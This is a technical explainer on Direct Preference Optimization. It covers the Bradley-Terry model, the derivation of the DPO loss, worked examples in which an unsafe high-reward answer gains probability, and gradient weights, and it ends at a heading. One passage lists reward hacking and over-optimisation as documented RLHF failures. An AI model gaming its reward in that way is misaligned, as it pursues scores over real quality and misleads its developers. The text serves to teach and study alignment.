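# Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) as the base objective for safety-constrained and risk-aware alignment

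## Preference pairs, the reference model and the aim of DPO

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons between answers. Each training example consists of a prompt and two responses, one labeled as better. Training raises the probability of the better response relative to the worse one, and measures each change against a frozen copy of the model from before training. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, presented DPO as a simpler way to reach a goal that developers had previously pursued with reinforcement learning.

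Researchers who want safer models have often kept the DPO loss and added a limit on expected harm, a margin between safe and unsafe answers, or a measure of rare and severe outcomes. Whether such an addition helps depends on what the DPO loss already does.

### A language model as a distribution over responses

A language model works on tokens, the words or pieces of words into which software splits a text. For any sequence of tokens the network outputs a distribution over a vocabulary, as Xiao and Zhu (2026), in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, describe it: one probability for every token that could come next. To write a response, the software draws a token from that distribution, appends it, and runs the network again. The probability of the whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

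π(y|x) = π(y₁|x) · π(y₂|x, y₁) · … · π(y_T|x, y₁, …, y_T−1)

Here x is the prompt, y is the response and T is its length in tokens. π is the *policy*, the reinforcement learning term for the model being trained. A response of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9 has probability 0.18. Full answers have far smaller probabilities. For example, 200 tokens with probability 0.8 each give about 4 × 10⁻²⁰. The formulas therefore use logarithms, which turn the product into a sum and keep the numbers manageable. The natural logarithm of the 200-token answer's probability is about −44.6.

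Pretraining on a very large body of text produces a *base model*, which predicts the next token. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes this model as continuing a user's text instead of answering it. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) turns the base model into an assistant by training it on prompts paired with good responses, so that it gives those responses high probability. The resulting model usually serves as the *reference model*, written π_ref. The policy starts as a copy of π_ref, and π_ref stays fixed.

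A demonstration gives a model one good answer to imitate, but no information about which of two plausible answers is worse. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. A model should know about it but not assert it in half of its answers. They also observe that people often find it easier to compare two responses than to write an expert one.

### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry model

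A *preference pair* consists of a prompt x, a preferred response y_w and a dispreferred response y_l (w for "win", l for "lose"). In the setting Rafailov and colleagues describe, the SFT model generates two responses to the same prompt and a human labeller picks the one they prefer.

To learn from such choices one needs an assumption about how they come about. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, under which every response has a hidden numerical reward r(x,y) and the probability of preferring one response to another depends on the difference in their rewards:

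P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp r(x,y₁) / [exp r(x,y₁) + exp r(x,y₂)] = σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂))

The logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. If one response has reward 2 and the other has reward 1, the difference is 1 and σ(1) is about 0.73, so labellers should choose the first response about 73 times in 100. They should split evenly when the rewards are equal, and choose the higher-reward response about 95 times in 100 when the difference is 3.

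Rewards of 102 and 101 would give the same preference probability of 0.73. Comparisons can measure only differences in reward, not its absolute level, so one can add any amount that depends only on the prompt without changing any predicted choice. The derivation of the DPO loss uses this property. The assumption also places all responses to a prompt on one scale, so no set of rewards can fit the preferences of people who prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

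### The three stages of RLHF

DPO set out to simplify *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which begins with the supervised fine-tuning described above. In its second stage developers fit a *reward model*, a network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs one number. They often build it from the SFT model with an extra layer on top, and they train it to minimise

−E[log σ(r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l))]

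where E is the average over the preference pairs. If the reward model puts the preferred response one point ahead, the pair contributes 0.31 to the loss. If it puts that response one point behind, the pair contributes 1.31.

In the third stage the policy writes responses to prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to maximise

E[r(x,y)] − β KL(π || π_ref)

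The first term is the average reward of the policy's own responses. The second is a penalty for differing from the reference model, and the coefficient β sets its strength. Text consists of discrete tokens, so developers cannot simply differentiate the reward through sampling. Their standard solution is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits the size of each update. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) points out that PPO also needs a critic, another network that estimates how much reward to expect. That makes four models, counting the policy, the reference model and the reward model.

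### The KL penalty and its direction

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence of the policy from the reference model is

KL(π || π_ref) = E[log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x)], with y drawn from π

The expression in brackets is the *log-ratio* of a response, which is its log-probability under the policy minus its log-probability under the reference model. KL divergence averages the log-ratio over responses that the policy produces. It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise.

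The order of the two distributions in the KL divergence matters. Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, to which the reference model assigns probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. A policy that never gives the rarer response has a divergence KL(π || π_ref) of log(1/0.9), about 0.11, while a policy that gives only the rarer response has a divergence of log(1/0.1), about 2.3. This order suits safety work, because a policy can drop a rare harmful answer and still have a small divergence. The reverse divergence, KL(π_ref || π), would be infinite if the policy dropped either response altogether.

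Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty as background to their method, without testing them. First, the reward model learned from answers written by the SFT model and is accurate only near those answers, so a policy that moves far away can reach responses that score well by mistake. Second, without a penalty the policy may collapse onto a single high-reward answer. For example, a policy that always returned the 200-token response from earlier would have a divergence of 44.6, which lowers the objective by about 4.5 at β = 0.1. Compared with leaving the reference model unchanged, this collapse would improve the objective only if it raised the average reward by more than 4.5 points. At β = 0.01 the threshold falls to 0.45.

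The penalty does not guarantee either result. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026), a review, lists three documented failures of RLHF: reward hacking (high scores for reasons other than quality), collapse onto a few outputs, and over-optimisation, in which the reward model's score keeps rising while true quality falls. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) examines diversity by comparing answers to open-ended questions after successive stages of training. It finds that the answers are already strikingly similar after SFT, so staying close to the SFT model can preserve only the variety that remains at that stage.

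### What DPO removed and what it kept

DPO trains a model on a fixed set of preference pairs with an ordinary classification loss. It removes the separate reward model and the sampling of new responses during training. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, notes that skipping this sampling saves work that PPO requires.

Rafailov and colleagues keep the same objective, expected reward minus a KL penalty, and the Bradley-Terry model. They take a known formula for the policy that maximises this objective and solve it for the reward. The reward of a response is then β times its log-ratio plus a term that depends only on the prompt, so the policy also serves as the reward model. In their experiments, on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO controlled the sentiment of generated text better than PPO-based RLHF, and it matched or improved on the quality of summaries and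 single-turn dialogue.

Like the older method, DPO is limited by learning from only one preference label per pair. A response that explains in detail how to bypass a security system may well be preferred for its helpfulness, and a single label cannot also record that the response is dangerous.

### Three dangers that go by the name of risk

Papers that build on DPO use "risk" to mean different things. *Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization via Risk-aware Stepwise Alignment* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) sorts these meanings into constraint violation, model drift and data noise.

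A constraint violation is a harmful response, in particular one that is rare, hard to detect and severe. Two models can have the same average harm per response even if one is often a little rude and the other rarely gives working instructions for a weapon. A *risk-neutral* method, which uses only averages, rates them equally. Methods that address constraint violations assign each response a cost c(x,y), separate from its reward, and some replace the average cost with a measure that gives more weight to the worst cases.

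Model drift is damage to the reference model's abilities or habits that no preference pair tests. The KL penalty is there partly to prevent this damage. Zhang and colleagues doubt that the penalty is enough, and they argue for a stronger term largely for that reason.

The third danger lies in the labels. Annotators disagree, their judgements vary with context, and the weight people give to uncertain outcomes differs systematically from the outcomes' probabilities. Liu and colleagues add that standard DPO assumes uniform preferences and so biases a model towards the majority of its annotators. Some disagreement is harmless because the Bradley-Terry model allows for it. For example, if two responses have rewards of 2 and 1, the model predicts that 27 labels in 100 will favour the lower-reward response. Labels cause problems when they depart from this pattern, whether through error, through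 malice or because two groups of people want different things.

A method that protects against one danger does not necessarily protect against the others. Zhang and colleagues' method addresses severe harm and drift, but not noisy labels. A method that corrects for flipped labels can still treat a catastrophic answer as merely the worse of the two in a pair.

### DPO in the training recipes of 2025 and 2026

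Developers' reports published between December 2025 and October 2026 show DPO in regular use, though often in a changed form. *WildTrace* (2026), a study of training-data detection, describes modern post-training as typically a combination of SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning, but the order varies. In *Olmo 3*, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) apply DPO after SFT and before reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether an answer is correct. The older OLMo 2 models were trained in the same order, according to *OLMo-Detect* (2026), while training of the preliminary assistant in *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) ends with DPO. *Jais 2* (2026), on a family of Arabic-centred models, reports using DPO for the preference stage. In *Apertus 1.5*, a fully open model from Swiss public institutions, Xu, Turki and colleagues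 (2026) apply DPO after reinforcement learning.

The purpose of DPO has also widened, and Ettinger and colleagues use it to make a reasoning model more capable. Further fine-tuning on answers from Qwen3 32B, a strong open model, lowered their model's performance, but training it to prefer such answers over those from the much weaker Qwen3 0.6B raised it. About 12,000 of their 200,000 prompts come from safety datasets. Even for these, the label depends on which model wrote the answer, and nobody judged which answer was less harmful.

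Their later reinforcement learning stage omits the KL penalty, and they report no over-optimisation or instability. This is consistent with the first reason for having a penalty, because a program that compares an answer with the correct one stays accurate as the policy changes. However, language models acting as judges supplied part of the reward, so this is not a clean test.

The largest departure from the 2023 method is *online* DPO, in which the policy writes new responses throughout training and a second model ranks them. This keeps the DPO loss but brings back the sampling and the separate scorer that DPO had removed. *Ministral 3* (2026) describes the procedure for a family of small models from Mistral. For each prompt, the policy produces two responses, a reward model estimates the probability that each is the better one, and the loss weights both by those probabilities. A response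 stuck in an endless loop automatically counts as the loser. Mistral reports significantly better alignment with human preferences than from DPO on fixed pairs. *Phoenix-VL 1.5 Medium Technical Report* (2026) describes the same weighting by probability, known as soft labels, which gives a judgement made with 55% confidence only a weak effect.

Xu and colleagues tried DPO both on fixed pairs and online. Online DPO alone worked for their 8-billion-parameter model, but it left the 70-billion version with short, brittle responses, so they trained the larger model on fixed pairs first. They set β to 25 for the fixed pairs and 0.1 online. Most of that difference arises because the fixed-pair version divides each log-ratio by the number of tokens, so for a 250-token response a β of 25 acts like an ordinary β of 0.1. Safety scores rose by 3.9 points on the smaller model and 5.4 on the larger, although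 training included no separate cost term for harm. The judge rated truthfulness, helpfulness, honesty and instruction following for the fixed pairs, and only helpfulness for the online ones.

DPO is not universal. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) and *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), on open models from the chip company Nvidia, list SFT, reinforcement learning and RLHF as their main stages, and *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes running reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards and RLHF jointly. Ettinger and colleagues remark that most recent efforts to build reasoning models had skipped preference tuning. All of these reports cover open-weight models, so they don't show how much DPO is used to train the strongest proprietary systems.

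## Deriving the DPO loss from KL-regularised reward maximisation

The claim that DPO optimises the RLHF objective without a separate reward model rests on a short derivation. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides it into two parts. The first, which predates DPO, finds the policy that maximises expected reward minus the KL penalty. The second inverts that result to express the reward in terms of the policy, then fits this reward to preference pairs.

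### The policy that maximises the objective

Take a single prompt x and any reward function r. The objective is

J(π) = E[r(x,y)] − β KL(π || π_ref), with y drawn from π

If the policy can be any distribution at all, its answers to one prompt place no limit on its answers to another, so one can maximise J for each prompt separately. The KL divergence is itself an average over responses drawn from π. Both terms therefore fit under one average:

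J(π) = E[r(x,y) − β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))]

Dividing by −β turns the maximisation into a minimisation, because β is positive:

−J(π)/β = E[log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) − r(x,y)/β]

The number r/β is the logarithm of exp(r/β), so it can move inside the other logarithm:

−J(π)/β = E[log(π(y|x) / (π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β)))]

This would be a KL divergence if the denominators summed to 1 over all responses. In general they don't. Their sum, known as the partition function, is

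Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β)

Z(x) depends on the prompt, the reference model, the reward and β, but not on the policy π. Dividing by it gives a proper distribution:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

The denominator in the previous average is therefore Z(x) π*(y|x). Its logarithm splits into log Z(x) and log π*(y|x), which leaves

−J(π)/β = KL(π || π*) − log Z(x)

and, after multiplying by −β,

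J(π) = β log Z(x) − β KL(π || π*)

Only the second term depends on the policy, so the best policy minimises the KL divergence from π*. By Gibbs' inequality, a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The proof uses log t ≤ t − 1, with equality only at t = 1. Setting t = π*/π and averaging under π gives −KL(π || π*) = E[log(π*/π)] ≤ E[π*/π] − 1. The average of π*/π is the total probability that π* gives to responses π can produce, which is at most 1. So −KL is at most zero, and π = π* is the only maximiser.

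*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes π* as the reference policy "tilted by exponentiated reward". The tilt multiplies each response's probability by exp(r/β) and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022), published a year before DPO, treats the reference model as a prior belief over responses, the exponentiated reward as evidence, and π* as the posterior. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) extends the same proof from a single answer y to the whole sequence of states that an agent passes through.

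The formula is hard to use directly because Z(x) is a sum over all possible responses. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰⁰ possible responses of 200 tokens. Rafailov and colleagues point out that even estimating Z(x) takes a lot of computation. RLHF avoids the sum by using reinforcement learning to approximate π*, and DPO uses a loss in which Z(x) cancels.

### Three responses worked through

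Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses. Response A is safe and helpful, B is unsafe and more detailed, and C is a refusal. The reward measures helpfulness alone, and β is 1.

| Response | π_ref | Reward r | exp(r) | π_ref × exp(r) | π* | log(π*/π_ref) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: safe and helpful | 0.5 | 1 | 2.718 | 1.359 | 0.433 | −0.143 |
| B: unsafe, more detailed | 0.2 | 2 | 7.389 | 1.478 | 0.471 | 0.857 |
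| C: refusal | 0.3 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.300 | 0.096 | −1.143 |
| Sum | 1 | | | Z = 3.137 | 1 | |

The probability of B, the unsafe answer, rises from 0.2 to 0.471, making it the most likely response. B has the highest reward because the reward does not account for harm, and π* is the exact optimum for that reward.

A's probability falls from 0.5 to 0.433, even though its reward of 1 is above the reference model's average of 0.9. A response gains probability only if its reward exceeds β log Z(x), which is 1.143 here, and B's high reward raises this threshold above A's reward. An unsafe answer with a high reward can therefore take probability from a good safe answer, even if no labeller disliked the safe one.

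β controls how far this goes. At β = 10 the optimal probabilities are 0.504, 0.223 and 0.274, close to the reference model. At β = 0.1 the policy gives B with probability 0.9999. A larger β slows the shift towards B, but at any finite value B gains probability.

### Turning the optimum into a loss on pairs

The second part of the derivation starts by taking logarithms of the formula for π*:

log π*(y|x) = log π_ref(y|x) + r(x,y)/β − log Z(x)

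Solving for the reward gives

r(x,y) = β log(π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

The last term is the same for every response to the prompt, so subtracting the reward of the dispreferred response from that of the preferred one removes it:

r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l) = β log(π*(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π*(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x))

In the example, B is exactly 1 above A and A is 1 above C in the last column of the table, which matches the differences between their rewards. Each entry is lower than the corresponding reward by β log Z(x) = 1.143.

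So far nobody has had to assume anything about how people choose, as *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) makes clear: the identity comes from the regularised objective and holds under any model of preferences. The Bradley-Terry model enters at the next step. It makes the probability of preferring y_w to y_l equal to σ of the reward difference, so

P(y_w preferred to y_l) = σ(β log(π*(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π*(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)))

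The right-hand side contains neither a reward model nor Z(x). In the example, it predicts that labellers choose B over A 73% of the time, A over C 73% of the time, and B over C 88% of the time.

We call β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) the implicit reward of π, the policy in training. Any policy is the optimal policy for its own implicit reward. Substituting the implicit reward into the formula for Z(x) turns each term into π_ref × (π/π_ref) = π. These terms sum to 1, so the optimum is π itself. Finding the implicit reward that best explains the labels therefore also gives the optimal policy for that reward, without a second stage of optimisation.

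"Best explains" has its usual statistical meaning of maximum likelihood. If the labels are independent, the probability of the whole dataset is the product of the probabilities of the individual labels. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum. Changing the sign turns a quantity to maximise into one to minimise, and dividing by the number of pairs gives an average. The result is the DPO loss:

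L_DPO(π) = −E[log σ(β log(π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)))]

with the average taken over the preference pairs. It is the reward-model loss from RLHF with the implicit reward in place of a separate network's output. For each pair a computer needs four log-probabilities, those of the two responses under the policy and under the reference model. The next section takes up the gradient of this loss.

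The average in J is over responses sampled from the policy, while the average in L_DPO is over response pairs collected beforehand. L_DPO contains no KL divergence term, and only β and π_ref remain from the penalty.

Rafailov and colleagues extend the derivation to rankings of more than two responses. They use the Plackett-Luce model, a generalisation of Bradley-Terry in which a person picks a favourite from the full set, then a favourite from what remains, and so on. The probability of each pick is exp(r) for the chosen response divided by the sum of exp(r) over the responses still available. The term that depends only on the prompt multiplies the numerator and denominator of every such fraction equally, so Z(x) cancels again. The shortcut makes DPO less flexible. Its main downside, according to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of that field, is that it can learn only from preferences,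 whereas other methods can use any reward, including one that a program computes.

### Why minimising the loss recovers the same policy

With repeated labels, the loss has its minimum where the predicted probabilities match the observed frequencies. Suppose 73.1% of labellers prefer B to A. If m is the reward margin of B over A, the average loss on this pair is

−0.731 log σ(m) − 0.269 log σ(−m)

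The expected loss is smallest when σ(m) = 0.731, which means m = 1, the true reward difference. The minimum is 0.582, compared with 0.693 for a policy equal to the reference model. The loss cannot reach zero because no single prediction can match labellers who disagree.

If the loss fixes every reward difference, it also fixes the policy, because the differences determine the relative sizes of the ratios π/π_ref and the requirement that probabilities sum to 1 sets their scale. In the example, B's reward is 1 higher than A's and A's is 1 higher than C's, which recovers the probabilities 0.433, 0.471 and 0.096 for A, B and C.

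More generally, *RLHF and IIA* (2023) proves by contradiction that RLHF and DPO end at the same policy when they use the same preference pairs, provided the reward-model loss has a minimiser. The reward-model loss at a reward r equals the DPO loss at r's optimal policy, because both depend on the same reward differences. Suppose r minimises the reward-model loss, but some other policy has a lower DPO loss than r's optimal policy. That policy's implicit reward would then have a lower reward-model loss than r, which is impossible.

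This result holds even if people's preferences do not follow the Bradley-Terry model. *Enhancing LLM Safety Through a Theoretical Minimax Game Lens* (2025) restates a proposition by Azar and colleagues that shows this. If the true preferences do not fit the model, RLHF and DPO both fit the same wrong rewards. Showing that DPO solves the same problem as RLHF therefore requires weaker assumptions than showing that DPO finds the policy that is best for people, and it does not guarantee that the reward accounts for harm.

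### Rewards that differ only by prompt

Rafailov and colleagues call two reward functions equivalent if their difference depends only on the prompt: r′(x,y) = r(x,y) + f(x). Equivalent rewards predict the same preferences, like the rewards of 102 and 101 in the previous section, and have the same optimal policy. Adding f(x) to the reward multiplies each π_ref exp(r/β) and their sum Z(x) by exp(f(x)/β), so the ratio doesn't change. In the example, rewards of −49, −48 and −50 would produce the same π* as 1, 2 and 0.

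Rewards therefore fall into classes, and no set of preference pairs can distinguish rewards in the same class. Rafailov and colleagues show in Theorem 1 that every class contains a reward of the form β log(π/π_ref) for some policy π, provided that β > 0 and the reference model gives every response a positive probability. To prove this, they take any reward r in the class and subtract β log Z(x), which depends only on the prompt. This leaves β log(π_r/π_ref), where π_r is the optimal policy for r.

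Each class has exactly one such member. If two policies had implicit rewards that differed by f(x), one policy would be exp(f(x)/β) times the other for every response. Each policy's probabilities sum to 1, so the factor must be 1 and f(x) must be 0. DPO selects the member for which Z(x) equals 1. In the example, its rewards are −0.143, 0.857 and −1.143.

Subtracting β log Z(x) also provides a baseline for reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues interpret the term as a measure of how much reward is available from the reference model's answers to a given prompt. Without a baseline, PPO's updates can vary widely from sample to sample, because a mediocre answer to an easy prompt may score higher than an excellent answer to a hard one. Developers have estimated the baseline with PPO's critic or with the reward of a single human-written answer. DPO's implicit reward needs no such estimate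 because it already includes the subtraction.

Theorem 1 shows that replacing the reward model with a policy loses no generality, because for any preferences a Bradley-Terry reward can describe, there is a policy that describes them too. The theorem concerns only which rewards can be represented, and it allows the policy to be any distribution, so it does not show that a particular network can represent the required policy or that training will find it. It also does not show which class of rewards is right, since classes that rank A above B and classes that rank B above A can both be represented.

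This equivalence matters for safety because pairwise labels do not measure how harmful a response is in absolute terms. If every response to a prompt is dangerous, the labels can identify the least bad one, but the same labels could come from harmless responses that differ in quality. Preference pairs alone therefore cannot supply the harm level needed to enforce a limit such as "average harm below 0.1", which is one reason some methods keep a separate cost.

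### How the objective weighs good and bad outcomes

At the optimum the divergence KL(π || π*) is zero, so the objective reaches

J(π*) = β log Z(x) = β log E_ref[exp(r(x,y)/β)]

where E_ref is the average over responses from the reference model. In the example the value is 1.143. The direct calculation agrees: π* has an expected reward of 1.375 and a KL divergence of 0.232, and the difference is 1.143. Leaving the reference model unchanged gives 0.9.

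The exponential weights high rewards more than the plain mean does. For rewards that vary little relative to β, the value is approximately

E_ref[r] + Var_ref[r] / (2β)

where Var_ref is the variance under the reference model. In the example the variance is 0.49, so the approximation gives 0.9 + 0.245 = 1.145. Spread in the rewards raises the value, because the policy can move towards the good responses and away from the bad ones.

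Low rewards have little effect on the optimal value. Suppose C were a disaster with a reward of −100 instead of a refusal with a reward of 0. The reference model's average would fall from 0.9 to −29.1, but the optimal value would fall only from 1.143 to 1.043. Reversing the two signs gives −β log E_ref[exp(−r/β)], which is much more sensitive to low rewards. It would fall from 0.671, which is already below the mean of 0.9, to −98.8.

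The small effect on the optimal value is reasonable in one respect, since a policy optimised against a reward that penalises the disaster can stop producing it. The formula gives the best value that optimisation can reach from a given reference model, not the value of a policy already in use. For a fixed policy, J is risk-neutral in the reward. It is almost the same for a policy that always earns 1 as for one that earns 2.02 in 99 cases out of 100 and −100 in the remaining one, as long as their divergences from the reference model are equal.

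The KL penalty does not make the objective more cautious, because it penalises any move away from the reference model, whether towards safety or towards harm. In the example, the best policy that never gives B, the unsafe answer, reaches an objective of only 0.506, which is worse than leaving the reference model unchanged. Later sections change the objective or the preference pairs to reverse that ranking.

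### The assumptions behind each step

Each step of the derivation relies on a condition that may fail in practice.

| Step | Assumption | What happens in the example without it |
|---|---|---|
| Defining Z(x) and π* | Rewards are finite | With an infinite reward for B, Z(x) is infinite and π* does not exist |
| Taking logarithms to solve for r | Full support: π_ref gives every response a positive probability | If π_ref gives B probability 0, so does π*, whatever B's reward, and B has no log-ratio |
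| Putting the reward difference into σ | Labels follow the Bradley-Terry model | No set of rewards reproduces the label frequencies |
| Replacing π* with the policy in training | The policy class, meaning all policies the network can represent, contains π* | Training has to settle for different probabilities |
| Taking the minimum of the loss as π* | The data contains enough comparisons of the relevant responses | With only A–B pairs, the loss leaves C's probability open |

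The Bradley-Terry assumption requires more than consistent rankings of responses. In *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) show that preferences fit the model exactly when their log-odds sum to zero around every triangle of responses. The log-odds of a preference is the logarithm of the probability of choosing the first response divided by the probability of choosing the second. In the example, the log-odds are 1 for B over A, 1 for A over C and −2 for C over B, so they sum to zero. Now suppose labellers choose B over C only 73 times in 100 instead of 88. Everyone can still agree that B is better than A and A is better than C, but the sum is now 1. If each pair is compared equally often in the data, the best-fitting rewards predict 66 choices in 100 for B over A, 66 for A over C and 80 for B over C, while the true figure is 73 for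 all three. Wills and colleagues prove that a larger network does not remove this kind of error.

Their analysis also assumes finite log-odds, which means that no preference is unanimous. If every labeller always prefers B to C, a larger reward gap always fits the labels better, so the loss has no minimum at a finite gap. The minimiser that the proof of equivalence with RLHF relies on then does not exist. Real datasets often have only one label per pair, which makes the preference look unanimous. The section after next examines how DPO behaves in this case.

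Full support holds almost automatically for a language model, because the softmax never returns an exact zero. But a response to which the reference model assigns probability 10⁻²⁰ satisfies the assumption and will still be missing from any dataset of a million sampled answers. The condition on the data is harder to meet. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) gives a sufficient version of it. If the sampling of pairs and the reference model both give every response a positive probability, the loss averaged over that sampling has exactly one minimiser.

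The data doesn't have to compare every pair. In the example, comparisons of A with B and of B with C are enough, because under the Bradley-Terry model they also determine the difference between A and C. But if the data only compares A with B, the loss fixes only the ratio π(B)/π(A), at 1.087. A policy with probabilities 0.048, 0.052 and 0.9 then has the same loss as π*, although it chooses C, the refusal, nine times out of ten. If C were instead an unsafe answer that nobody had labelled, a policy could give that answer nine times out of ten without increasing the loss. The derivation doesn't determine what the policy does with such responses, which depends on how training starts and how the network generalises.

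The first part of the derivation maximises over all distributions, so it is easy to overlook the assumption that the network can represent the optimal policy π*. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) works out what replaces π* when the network cannot represent it. Among the implicit rewards that the network can produce, DPO selects the one whose predicted preference probabilities are closest to the true ones, measured by the KL divergence for each pair and weighted by the number of comparisons of that pair. The outcome therefore depends on which comparisons the dataset contains. In an example with rewards equivalent to 1, 2 and 0 and a policy with one adjustable parameter, the paper shows that DPO can produce a policy with a lower average reward than the reference model, even with unlimited clean labels.

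Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue for a further condition. They hold that substituting π* into the Bradley-Terry model is valid only if π* gives the preferred response a higher probability than the dispreferred one. They start from a correct observation. Rearranging the formula for the reward difference gives

log(π*(y_w|x) / π*(y_l|x)) = log(π_ref(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)) + (r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l)) / β

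so a preferred response can remain the less likely one if the reference model disfavours it strongly enough. This happens in the example at β = 2, where π* is 0.494, 0.326 and 0.180. B has the higher reward, but A is still more likely.

The substitution still works in that case. Twice the log-ratio is 0.977 for B and −0.023 for A, and the difference is 1, exactly the reward difference. The derivation requires only that B become more likely relative to A than it was under the reference model, not that B become more likely than A. Yang and colleagues describe the less likely preferred response as RLHF's optimal trade-off between reward and divergence. Their finding is therefore better understood as a property of the objective that both methods share than as a gap between them. This is a serious concern for safety work because a safe answer can be preferred in every comparison and still be less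 likely than an unsafe one after training. Anyone who needs the safe answer to be more likely than the unsafe one has to add that requirement separately.

The sentiment experiment from the previous section shows how well DPO optimises the objective in practice, because Rafailov and colleagues knew the true reward, which was a classifier's score for how positive a film review was. A fine-tuned GPT-2-large, a small language model from 2019, wrote four continuations for each of 25,000 opening fragments, and the researchers used the classifier's scores to form six preference pairs per fragment. Across 22 training runs covering several methods and settings, they repeatedly measured the average true reward and the KL divergence from the reference model. DPO achieved the highest reward at every level of divergence, even higher than PPO trained directly on the classifier's scores.

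PPO with the true reward has the same optimum as DPO, so its shortfall must come from the difficulty of reinforcement learning. The conditions also suited DPO, since the reference model wrote all the responses and the dataset compared every pair among the four. DPO did well on this small task even though the labels departed from the derivation in one respect. The response that the classifier scored higher always won, whereas under the Bradley-Terry model with finite rewards the weaker response wins occasionally.

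## What the log-ratio loss does during training

The derivation shows where the DPO loss has its minimum. Training starts at the reference model, lowers the loss in many small steps, and may stop long before it reaches that minimum. What the policy learns therefore depends on how strongly each step acts on each pair.

### One training step

Each training step starts with a batch of preference pairs, 64 by default in the original work. For each pair, the software runs the policy on the prompt and the preferred response, then sums the log-probabilities of the response tokens only. It does the same for the dispreferred response.

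The loss also needs the same two sums under the reference model. That model never changes, so developers can compute its sums in advance. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes doing this for all pairs before the first update, which saves keeping a second model in memory. The rest of the step is short:

1. Subtract the reference model's sum from the policy's sum for each response. This gives the two log-ratios.
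2. Multiply both by β to get the implicit rewards.
3. Subtract the dispreferred response's implicit reward from the preferred one's. The result is the reward margin m.
4. Compute −log σ(m) and average it over the batch.
5. Change the policy's parameters in the direction that lowers this average, and leave the reference model alone.

Suppose the reference model gives the preferred response a log-probability of −120 and the dispreferred one −100. The policy starts as a copy of the reference model, so both log-ratios are 0, the margin is 0 and the loss is log 2, or 0.693. Every pair in the dataset starts with the same log-ratios, margin and loss.

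Some steps later, the policy's log-probabilities are −118 for the preferred response and −103 for the dispreferred one. The log-ratios are now +2 and −3. With β = 0.1, the implicit rewards are 0.2 and −0.3, the margin is 0.5 and the loss is 0.474. The dispreferred response is still about 3.3 million times as likely as the preferred one, because the loss measures only changes from the reference model. Log-ratios of −1 and −6 would give the same loss, even though the preferred response would be less likely than under the reference model. A later section covers this problem.

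### The gradient and its weight

The gradient follows from the chain rule. The derivative of −log σ(m) with respect to m is −σ′(m)/σ(m). Since σ′(m) = σ(m)(1 − σ(m)), this equals −(1 − σ(m)), which is −σ(−m). The reference model's log-probabilities are constants, so the margin changes with the policy's parameters only through

∇m = β [∇log π(y_w|x) − ∇log π(y_l|x)]

Multiplying the two gives the gradient for one pair:

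∇L = −β σ(−m) [∇log π(y_w|x) − ∇log π(y_l|x)]

Training moves against the gradient. The bracket raises the log-probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the dispreferred one, and β σ(−m) sets the strength. (The appendix of the original paper prints this weight with the two responses swapped. The version in its main text is correct.)

The weight σ(−m) is the probability that the policy's implicit rewards assign to the opposite label. It is 0.5 at the start of training and 0.378 in the example above.

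| Margin m | Difference between the log-ratios at β = 0.1 | Loss | Weight σ(−m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −20 | 2.127 | 0.881 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.474 | 0.378 |
| 2 | 20 | 0.127 | 0.119 |
| 5 | 50 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

The loss gives almost the full weight to pairs that the implicit reward orders wrongly and very little to pairs that it orders correctly by a wide margin, though the weight never reaches zero.

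The weight doesn't depend on how bad the dispreferred response is. Whether that response is a clumsy sentence or instructions for making a poison, the pair starts with a weight of 0.5 and loses weight at the same rate as its margin grows. To make severe harm count for more, a method has to change the weight, the margin or the data.

The weight also applies to the whole response, so every token's gradient gets the same coefficient. In a dispreferred answer, the loss pushes down the probability of a harmless introduction with the same weight as the dangerous line that follows it. If both responses open with the same tokens, however, the terms for those tokens cancel, and the training signal starts at the first token where the responses differ.

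### What happens without the weight

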